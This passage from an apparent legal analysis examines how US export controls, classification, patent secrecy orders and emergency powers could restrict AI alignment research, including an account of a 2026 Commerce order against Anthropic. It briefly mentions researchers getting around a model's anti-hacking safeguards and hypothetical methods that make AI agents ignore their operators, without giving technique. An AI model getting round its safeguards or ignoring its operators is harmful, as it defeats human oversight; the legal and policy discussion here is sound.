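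These proposals would have left the results of fundamental research outside the EAR while making it harder for foreign students to do the research. Universities and scientists objected in hundreds of comments. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they warned that the proposals would complicate or prevent many ordinary dealings with foreign students. Commerce withdrew the proposals in May 2006, dropped the country-of-birth test and set up a Deemed Export Advisory Committee. Lessard Templin, a law student, recounts that the committee went further than the critics had asked and found that the existing deemed-export rule no longer fitted national security needs or the global economy.

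Universities won because Commerce asked for their views and had time to reconsider. It had little legal obligation to ask. In a war, it could impose the rule first and consider comments afterward, as it did with chips in 2026.

*Mandate for Leadership* (2023) made the most direct call to narrow the exclusion. It is the policy book of Project 2025, a plan for a conservative administration organised by the Heritage Foundation. Its Commerce chapter, by the former Commerce official Thomas Gilman, recommended tightening the definition of fundamental research, arguing that authoritarian governments were exploiting open American universities through funding, students and recruitment. It also recommended tightening the deemed-export rules. Mayer Brown's guide for universities still quoted the existing definition in March 2026, more than a year into President Trump's second term. The administration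 has mostly addressed the same concern through grant conditions and audits, which already get universities to cut ties without a change to the definition.

### Controlling a technology under section 1758

Commerce could leave the exclusion as it is and add alignment methods to the list of controlled technologies. Section 1758 of ECRA, codified as section 4817 of title 50, was written for technologies too new to be on the list. It requires several steps:

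1. The president leads a review by Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
2. The agencies consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading.
3. The public gets a chance to comment.
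4. Commerce then sets the controls, which must at least require a licence for countries under a US embargo. An arms embargo is enough, so China is included.
5. The State Department proposes the same control to the relevant international export-control groups. If a group has not adopted it within three years, US officials decide whether national security justifies keeping it alone.

The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* still contained the comment requirement in April 2026. Because the requirement is part of section 1758 itself, ECRA's general exemption from rulemaking procedure does not remove it. But a university would struggle to enforce it because ordinary court review is unavailable.

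In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling exports in many fields, including AI, robotics and quantum computing. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* reported that universities and companies feared losing foreign collaborators. Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, said that Stanford, Harvard and MIT refuse export-controlled work as a matter of policy because every student must be able to take part. A broad control on AI could therefore have ended many projects with companies, even though the fundamental research exclusion still covered their results. Supporters replied that China was exploiting gaps in US law and that controls could preserve a lead in technologies that are hard to copy.

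Commerce said in the notice that it was not trying to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research. That was consistent with the rules, since a listing applies only to technology that is subject to the EAR. A listing would affect confidential company data that a university team uses and any findings the team decides to withhold.

The 2018 notice did not lead to a general control on AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticised Commerce for taking no further action after two rounds of comments, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on emerging and foundational technologies still not in place*. In 2022 the bureau stopped deciding whether each technology was "emerging" or "foundational", because the argument had delayed controls. It began calling them all "Section 1758 technology", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg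 explain, and proposed controls on four marine toxins. In a war the agencies could finish the review much faster, but they would still have to agree on a definition of the technology. That is difficult for alignment, because a definition that included methods for making models follow instructions would include much of commercial AI.

#### The control on model weights

ECRA also gives Commerce a general power to maintain the control list, so it can control a technology without using section 1758. It used that power for AI in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Besides limiting chip exports, the rule added an entry to the control list for the weights of the most powerful closed models and required a licence to export them anywhere in the world, with exceptions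 for companies based in closely allied countries.

The Commerce Department left the exclusion unchanged. The control was aimed at copies of models that companies kept secret and that rivals might steal or buy, so a laboratory that published even a very large model would not have needed a license.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said stifled American innovation, but it did not remove the text from the regulations until the chip rule of November 2026. Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the president rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, which conflates the announcement with the legal act. For about 18 months, the weights control remained in the regulations but had no practical effect.

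Commerce could restore the removed entry with a new rule that took effect on the day it was published. It also has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before it has decided on a permanent entry, and Mayer Brown suggested in June 2026 that Commerce might use it for AI models. Commerce could easily control unpublished weights either way, but to control weights that a university had posted online, it would also have to amend the rule on published information.

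### "Is informed" letters

An "is informed" letter lets Commerce require a licence without changing the control list, and ECRA authorises this kind of individual notice. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department normally writes privately to American makers of chips or chip-making equipment, naming Chinese customers that may be involved in weapons programmes, and often imposes public restrictions later.

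Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The recipient must comply as soon as the letter arrives.

#### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce's letter of June 2026 to the AI company Anthropic was much broader than usual. On 9 June Anthropic had publicly released a model called Fable 5. It had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with added safeguards against hacking. A US company, reportedly Amazon, then told officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic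 refused. Commerce's order therefore followed a refused request, and a researcher who refuses one can expect officials to consider compulsory powers next.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to ModernAction's *Export Controls Imposed on Anthropic Following Urgent Demand*, a summary of press reports. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

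Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government took the matter more seriously, and Sacks described the technique as making a cyber weapon usable. Neither side published enough for outsiders to judge who was right.

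Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, part of section 1758, lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by informing a person that a licence is required. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Neither section 744.22 nor section 1758 fit the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries and uses, but the order covered a Canadian accountant as much as a Chinese intelligence officer. Section 1758 allows interim controls on technology "identified" through the interagency process, and four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken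 place and said that none was required. That answer is reasonable for an ordinary letter, but it does not explain how Commerce could use section 1758 without first identifying a technology under it. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, probably referring to interim controls, since the bureau had already proposed the toxin controls under section 1758.

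#### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for that model. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the whole order after 18 days, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The public regained access on 1 July.

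In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to DW. It also promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Kessler told the House committee that other companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the government's voluntary review process. The 18-day order thus put considerable pressure on the whole industry to use that process.

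No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, reported that Legion dropped the case once access returned (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). A short control is hard to challenge because it can end before a judge rules on whether it is legal.

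#### Whether remote access is an export

The legal dispute was about what Anthropic's customers received. Users send requests and get answers over the internet, while the model's weights and code stay on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore argues that the exchange releases neither technology nor source code. It cites the bureau's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it.

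Commerce's best reply is that someone can copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But it is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make a chatbot's answers a release if it does not make object code one.

Rozenshtein offers the government a narrower theory. Some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology, because the EAR cover information needed to develop or use certain items. This would justify requiring a licence for those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them, which was in dispute. The theory also doesn't match the letter, in which Lutnick named the models and not their answers.

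Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control such use, and the bill was still pending in June. In November the bureau dealt with Chinese companies renting computing power abroad by requiring licences for chips going to the data centres that serve them, so it did not need to claim that remote use is an export. The legal case against the theory behind the June letter is therefore stronger than the case for it, although Commerce has not renounced the theory.

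#### What a letter could do to a university

The Anthropic case shows that Commerce can cut off a widely used AI system within hours, without a public explanation. It is much weaker evidence that the department could stop an academic paper. Anthropic sold access to its models but kept their weights and code secret, so the models were not fundamental research that the company intended to publish. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 was "published" because so many people used it. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, since the public could not obtain or pass on the software itself. Lutnick made no claim over published information, and the order did not test either provision that protects universities.

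A letter under section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR. A university that received one about a paper its researchers were free to publish could reply that the results were outside the regulations. But it would do so under threat of prosecution, and many university lawyers would advise the team to wait while the lawyers asked the department for clarification. Even if the university was right, the delay could cause a doctoral student to miss a conference deadline.

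The university would have a weaker argument against restrictions on material it had chosen to withhold, such as the weights of a model that a team had trained to deceive. Commerce could send a letter within hours requiring a licence before the team's Chinese member or a partner laboratory in London could access them. ECRA encourages the department to decide licence applications within about 30 days but does not require it to. While an application was pending, the team would have to exclude its Chinese member from part of the project.

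### Restricting what US persons do

The first three routes apply to information or goods. ECRA also lets the president control the activities of US persons that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security and intelligence services. The 2021 text of the law listed only military intelligence services, and Congress added the others at the end of 2022. Commerce can apply the controls through a regulation or, for weapons work, by individual letter.

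The exclusion does not protect a researcher here, because Commerce is controlling the researcher's help and not the information. For weapons work, ECRA requires a licence even for items outside its controls, and Commerce must refuse one if the help would contribute materially to the weapon. US persons include American citizens anywhere and anyone physically in the United States, so the rule covers an American professor on sabbatical in Singapore and an Indian student visiting the United States.

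For example, a professor may post a method for making AI agents follow instructions. If engineers at a Chinese military intelligence unit write to her with questions about applying it to their own system, she may need a licence to answer, even if everything she tells them is already in her paper. The restriction resembles the ITAR's rules on defence services, but it can apply even when no weapon on the State Department's list is involved.

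This route is a poor way to suppress papers, because publishing to the whole world is different from helping a particular user. It could do more damage to collaboration. In a war with China, Commerce could write regulations that treated joint research with a university laboratory funded by the Chinese military as support for that military. The wording of the 2022 amendment would give Commerce a plausible basis for this, and it could start from the Pentagon's list of Chinese institutions. An American alignment researcher could then be prosecuted for continuing a project with a co-author at such a laboratory, even if no grant paid for the work and both intended to publish all of it.

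## Restriction through classification and secrecy orders

Export controls limit what an American professor may share with foreigners, but she can usually still discuss her work with American colleagues and publish it. If the government classifies the work, she can do neither. NSDD-189 makes classification the proper way to restrict federally funded research. Officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, which limits the threat classification poses to open science in a war. Two statutes, however, allow the government to impose secrecy on private work. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons and materials, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications.

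### What officials can classify

Presidents set most of the classification rules by executive order. President Barack Obama signed the current one, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. The Congressional Research Service (2025) treated it as the order in force in a December 2025 overview of declassification, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* still linked to it as the governing text in September 2026. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only if all four of these conditions hold:

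- the official has written authority to classify, which comes from the president or an agency head;
- the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it;
- the information falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods or cryptology;
- the official decides that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can describe the damage.

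The categories are broad enough to include alignment work. One covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and another covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that relate to it. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A method that makes one of those companies' models ignore its instructions is therefore arguably a vulnerability in a national security system, even if a student found it in the public version. This leaves the condition about government ownership or control to protect most university research from classification.

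The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This protection is narrower than NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research, which includes applied work. Most alignment experiments are applied, and in a war against a rival AI power an official could find a clear link to national security in almost any of them.

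Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they seriously doubt the need for secrecy, they are supposed to leave the information unclassified. A university can't enforce these rules in court, because the order creates no legal rights. Agencies must let people who are already authorised to hold the information challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel, but a professor without a clearance could not use that process to defend her own paper.

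In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force blamed outdated methods for high error rates and frequent overclassification among the hundreds of officials who can classify information, ExecutiveGov reports. An official who cannot determine an earlier declassification date normally sets it ten years ahead, but may set it up to 25 years ahead. Most AI results would stop being useful in less than ten years.

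A wartime president could replace the order in a day and drop most of these limits. The limit to government information would be harder to drop, because the president's power to classify comes largely from managing the executive branch and its information, which gives no obvious authority over a private paper. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has authority to classify AI research in general, and that Congress would have to grant it.

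### Classification before, during and after a project

A university can handle classification most easily before an award, when it can still decline the project. If it accepts, it needs an institutional clearance, secure rooms and cleared staff.

Classification partway through a project does much more damage. The agency may classify the work after one of the periodic reviews that NSDD-189 prescribes, but researchers can also prompt the decision themselves. Under the executive order, a contractor or grantee that produces information it believes needs classifying must protect that information and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Because the duty depends on the researcher's belief, a professor who wonders whether a finding is sensitive is not yet bound, though it would be harder to argue this after writing "this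 ought to be secret" in an email.

Suppose an alignment group with five doctoral students finds a way to make AI agents ignore their operators, and the Pentagon office that funds the work classifies the method. All five students know how it works, but none has a clearance or has signed the nondisclosure agreement that the order requires. The same may be true of their supervisor. The American students can apply for clearances, which usually takes months, but the foreign students will almost certainly not get them. Without a clearance, a student may not put the method in a thesis, describe it in a job talk or work on it further.

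Two provisions of the order could soften this. If only a small part of a document is sensitive, officials should, where practicable, move that part to a classified addendum, so the group could ask to publish the rest. In an emergency, an agency head may also show classified information to people without clearances when necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. That might keep an indispensable student on a wartime project, but agencies must keep the number of such people small.

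The university might also dispute whether the agency could classify the method at all. Under a contract, the government buys research for its own use, so the results are plainly produced for it. A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the university normally owns the data. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data a grantee had generated and kept were not agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, because the agency had never obtained them. A university could use the same reasoning, although the case concerned a different law. The agency would reply that the executive order mentions grantees several times and that its definition of government records includes any material a grantee keeps under the agency's control. The wording of the award would probably decide the matter, so its clauses on data are as important to check as its clauses on publication.

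Classification can do little to restrict a paper once it is public. Officials may reclassify information that the government declassified and released, but the agency head must approve this in writing for each document, and the government must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The order contains no procedure for recalling a university paper that was never secret, and nobody could recover a preprint that thousands of people have downloaded. The government can still classify the next stage of the work if it funds it.

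### Professors with no federal contract

The government generally cannot classify the work of a professor funded by a foundation, because it did not commission her results and does not own or control them. An official who finds her draft alarming can ask her to delay publication. He can also classify his own agency's assessment of the draft, but that does not restrict her.

A government contract puts her results under the order and may come with a clearance. To get the clearance, she would have to sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement, which covers what she learns from classified briefings no matter who funds her later work. If she paraphrases a classified point in a new paper, the paper is classified too, without a new decision by a senior official. This is called derivative classification, and it accounts for most secrets. The government reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million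 derivative ones in fiscal 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

This could soon matter to people who test AI models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes how President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. An academic who helps with that process will learn which tests the government uses and which scores worry it. She may then find it difficult to publish her own evaluations on the same subject, because she will have to show that nothing in them came from the classified work, while a colleague who declined to help can publish freely.

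A researcher who wants to do both kinds of work can separate them by using different accounts, staff and notebooks, and by keeping dated records of which money paid for which result. Those records would be the best evidence if an official later argued that the government had a stake in an open paper.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to generate energy. Information stays in this category until the government declassifies or removes it.

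This definition does not depend on who did the work, so a physicist with no grant, clearance or contact with the government can create Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Mark and Scher note that the law also applies to academic researchers. Executive Order 13526 does not change this category, so a president cannot abolish it by changing that order.

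In 2001 the Energy Department used this power to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed without a US government contract.

A person who discloses Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can face life in prison. Someone who only has reason to believe the disclosure will have that effect can face ten years. The Act also lets the attorney general ask a federal court for an injunction against anyone who is about to break it, as the government did in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

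Alignment researchers can run into this law by accident. To test whether a chatbot would help someone build a nuclear weapon, evaluators need questions whose correct answers they know, and some of those answers are Restricted Data. A paper that prints a model's correct answer may therefore disclose a secret. Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US warheads. A university team without such a partner would be safer leaving weapon design out of its tests. The definition of Restricted Data does not cover the rest of alignment research, however dangerous the AI system being studied.

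### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent the government's power to order that inventions be kept secret, which it had used in both world wars. The patent office screens new applications, including provisional ones, and sends those on sensitive subjects to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must order secrecy and withhold the patent, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). These orders can apply even to inventors who received no government money.

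Secrecy orders come in three types. One mainly keeps the invention from countries that export rules already restrict, another handles classified inventions, and a general order forbids almost all disclosure. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order can face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the inventor can lose the right to a patent. An inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce or ask for compensation. In *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, law student Lily Nestor (2026) doubts that either helps much. She notes that inventors often don't know why the agency objected, and quotes a 1980 House report that called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

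Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show how often agencies use the power:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 |

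New orders rose nearly eightfold in four years, but none of the 2024 increase came from orders on private inventors. The Navy requested 168 of that year's 356 orders, and 145 were of the export-control type. The NSA, the agency most likely to be concerned about cryptography and AI, requested two in 2024 and none in the previous four years. The private share varies widely. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 43 private inventors among the 85 new orders of fiscal 2018. A speaker in the recorded talk *Your patent sucks* put the number at 18 for fiscal 2025, with 6,543 orders in effect.

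Agencies keep their list of sensitive subjects secret. The most recent public version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators, so an inventor cannot easily guess which subjects agencies now consider sensitive.

#### The 1978 orders

In April 1978 George Davida, who later dissented from the Public Cryptography Study Group's report, received the best-known secrecy order against a university inventor. It covered a cipher device for which he had sought a patent. He could not discuss the device with colleagues, and he could have gone to prison for giving a conference talk on it. His university's chancellor protested to the government, the press took up the case, and the patent office lifted the order in June.

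That spring the government issued a second secrecy order, covering the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler designed by a group of private inventors in Seattle. It withdrew the order later in the year after similar publicity. Davida and the Seattle group got their orders lifted through publicity rather than a court ruling. Both orders came in peacetime, and the agency would find it easier to resist such pressure in wartime, when it could point to battlefield losses.

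Private inventors have seldom gone to court over secrecy orders since. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought that orders on private inventors were particularly open to First Amendment challenge but knew of no such case, and Nestor (2026) found that inventors still rarely challenged orders on any grounds.

#### War and national emergency

In peacetime a secrecy order lasts a year, and the agency must decide each year that it is still necessary. An order in effect during a war lasts until one year after hostilities end, and one in effect during a national emergency declared by the president lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared over the Korean War in December 1950 formally ended only in 1978, so agencies could leave orders in place for decades without a yearly review. After the Second World War, by contrast, the patent office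 lifted more than 6,500 orders, according to the Wikipedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*.

Dozens of national emergencies are in force today, most of them to support sanctions, yet the patent office still describes its secrecy orders as lasting one year unless it renews them. This is probably because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires a president to name the statutes that an emergency brings into use. A president could remove the yearly review by adding one line to a proclamation naming the Invention Secrecy Act, and a war would remove it without a proclamation.

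#### What alignment researchers can do about it

Few alignment researchers seek patents, and this statute poses little danger to those who do not. The danger comes from university technology offices, which often file a provisional application shortly before a paper appears. A secrecy order that arrives before the preprint is online bars the team from posting it, but a later order protects almost nothing. US law gives inventors a year after publication to file, which Nestor regards as a growing weakness in the secrecy system. A team that fears an order can therefore publish first and file afterwards, though it will lose patent rights in many other countries.

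### A Restricted Data category for AI

A president who wanted to stop unfunded alignment papers would need something like the Atomic Energy Act for AI. Mark and Scher proposed such a law in September 2025. It would let the government classify sensitive AI findings even when private laboratories or universities produce them. They worry that published research could help someone build an AI system that nobody can control. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development.

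Congress would have to pass a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's power over anything of great economic or political importance, and AI plainly qualifies. The statute would have to name the agency, define what it may make secret, and provide a way to declassify findings that no longer need protection. It would also need penalties, a power to seek injunctions, and enough justification to survive the test courts apply to bans on publication.

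Rulemaking is also slow. Mark and Scher calculate that an ordinary rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review before it is proposed, 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. Rules for collecting information from companies need a separate approval that can take over 200 days. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI secrecy rules from these steps. Congress has already done much the same for export controls.

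A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which the government can guard, so a leaked nuclear paper gives a rival only part of what it needs. Someone who obtains an AI method can often try it on rented computers the same day, so a leaked AI method is more damaging and secrecy is less likely to last.

#### Which alignment results it would cover

The nuclear definition works fairly well because it is tied to a physical material and a type of weapon. Alignment research has no such boundary, and a definition based on subject, such as methods for making AI systems follow instructions, would cover ordinary commercial development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as alignment research and became a standard way of building chatbots. If it had been born secret, companies would have needed government permission to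 sell those chatbots.

Congress could instead use a threshold of computing power, as the 2025 control on model weights did. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold would miss most university work, because a small experiment can reveal a method that works on a very large model. It would mainly cover results that companies already keep secret.

A definition based on harm would come closest to what a wartime government wants. It might cover findings that would substantially help an enemy defeat the safeguards on American AI systems. That would include a working attack on a military model, but also much of the open literature on testing safeguards, which defenders use to repair them. The harm also depends on facts the author may not know, such as which model the Air Force will adopt next year.

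This uncertainty is hardest to reconcile with the born-secret idea in the Atomic Energy Act, which makes a student responsible for a secret as soon as she has it, before any official has seen it. A nuclear physicist can at least consult the Energy Department's published list of declassified subjects, but an alignment student would have no such guide at first. If the government published a detailed one, the enemy could learn from it which findings the government considered valuable.

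Congress could avoid part of the problem by requiring an official to decide on each result by a short deadline. Any order would expire unless the agency renewed it, as the patent law provides in peacetime. Researchers would then know whether they could publish. But officials would have to see the papers first, so the law would in effect require prepublication review for a whole field. Thousands of AI papers appear every month, and the review would need technical staff whom the AI companies also want to hire.

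Official policy on restriction has been mixed in 2026. The June executive order on advanced AI stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, as Lennett reports, but by December the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do AI-powered cryptography. A clearance rule for one field would be a much smaller step than a new category of secret, and Congress might find it easier to pass. Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, wants Congress to restrict classification instead, by taking over the rules from the president and strictly defining damage to national security. If the law also limited classification to government information, as the present rules do, a wartime president could not remove that limit by executive order.

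## What war and emergency laws add

A president can declare a national emergency alone, but only Congress can declare war. It last did so in June 1942, against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. American forces have since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration, and a war with China might start the same way. Declaring an emergency gives the president wide power over dealings with foreigners but very little over published papers. If Congress declares war, however, it becomes a crime to send a paper to someone in enemy territory without a licence.

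NSDD-189 would not block either kind of restriction, because it makes an exception for statutes.

### What a declared emergency unlocks

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency by signing a proclamation and names the statutes he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which presidents routinely do. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution. The powers themselves come from more than a hundred provisions in other laws, most of which have nothing to do with research.

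The most important emergency law for universities is the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), or IEEPA. The president may use it only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and he must report to Congress when he does. He may then regulate or prohibit almost any transaction involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Once the United States is in armed hostilities, whether or not war has been declared, he may also confiscate the property of foreigners who he determines took part in or aided the hostilities. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, as under ECRA.

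A wartime president could use these powers to forbid Americans to pay, contract with or provide services to any Chinese university. Treasury's sanctions on Iran already work roughly this way, and American universities rely on special licences for academic exchange with Iran. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic letter, sanctions on Russia extend to some cloud services. An order on China could therefore stop a professor from giving a co-author in Beijing remote access to her laboratory's computers.

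IEEPA can also support a full system of export controls. The old export statute lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the EAR in force through IEEPA emergencies. The fundamental research exclusion survived because it was part of the EAR. A president who wrote new restrictions under IEEPA would not have to include the exclusion, so a paper's protection would come from IEEPA's own limits.

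### The Berman Amendment

The main limit is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the export of information or informational materials to any country. The original text listed publications, films, tapes and similar items. Congress widened it in 1994 to cover any information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" (U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*). That wording easily covers a PDF on a preprint server.

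Courts have enforced the amendment. In *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc* (2003), a federal appeals court applied it to Iranian films, holding that the embargo did not prevent an American company from acquiring exclusive rights to them. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against the video app TikTok, partly because users' videos were informational materials.

The protection does not cover exports "otherwise controlled" under two sections of the old export statute, or acts that the espionage laws prohibit. Congress repealed those two sections in 2018 but left the references to them in IEEPA, and no court has settled the effect. The export exception may no longer cover anything, in which case the amendment protects more than before. Or the old sections may still count, because courts sometimes read a reference to a specific law as meaning that law as it stood when the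 reference was written. The government would also argue that ECRA has replaced the old sections.

Under the current rules, a published alignment paper should be safe on any of these readings, because published information is not subject to the EAR and so is not controlled for export. Commerce could threaten that protection by first narrowing the rules on published information and then claiming that the paper was "otherwise controlled". A university could reply that ECRA forbids Commerce to control what the president could not regulate under IEEPA. The two statutes would then refer to each other, and a court would have to decide which limit comes first.

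The amendment protects finished work much better than work in progress. Treasury's sanctions rules exempt materials only if they were complete when the transaction took place, and do not exempt substantive changes to them. In 2003 Treasury told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that editing manuscripts by Iranian authors needed a licence. It softened this position the following year, and after publishers and authors sued, it issued a general licence for ordinary publishing work. In an IEEPA emergency, a researcher could therefore send a Chinese colleague a finished paper but might need a licence to write a new one with him.

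Under two more exceptions, the president may not use IEEPA to stop travel, or to stop personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value". Emailing a colleague in Shanghai about a conference is plainly safe. Emailing him unpublished results is less safe, because Treasury could argue that a new method has value. A president who wanted to test that argument would probably choose a case involving money or a military laboratory.

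### How the Supreme Court reads emergency powers

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on most of the world. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise them. The government had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Act lists many specific powers but not the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

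Roberts also wrote that the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress, has no exception for emergency statutes. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that passage, so lower courts do not have to follow it. The three other justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough to decide the case.

The ruling would help researchers against only some orders. The tariffs failed because IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but the law does mention preventing and prohibiting exports. The dissenters wrote that nobody disputed the president's power to impose "even total embargoes" on a country's goods, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*. IEEPA would probably authorise an order against joint projects with Chinese laboratories, which looks much like an embargo. An order requiring a licence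 for all advanced AI research, including projects with no foreign members, money or equipment, would be far easier to challenge.

Legion LegalTech, which sued over the Anthropic letter, made both arguments, citing the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Legion dropped the case, so no judge has ruled on whether an AI model's answers count as informational materials.

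### If Congress declares war

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 is much harsher than IEEPA. Presidents once used part of it in national emergencies, but Congress ended that in 1977, apart from existing programmes. That part, which resembles IEEPA, now applies only "during the time of war", according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. Under the Act, a war begins at the midnight after Congress declares it, so a president's announcement or a vote to authorise military force would probably not bring that part into force.

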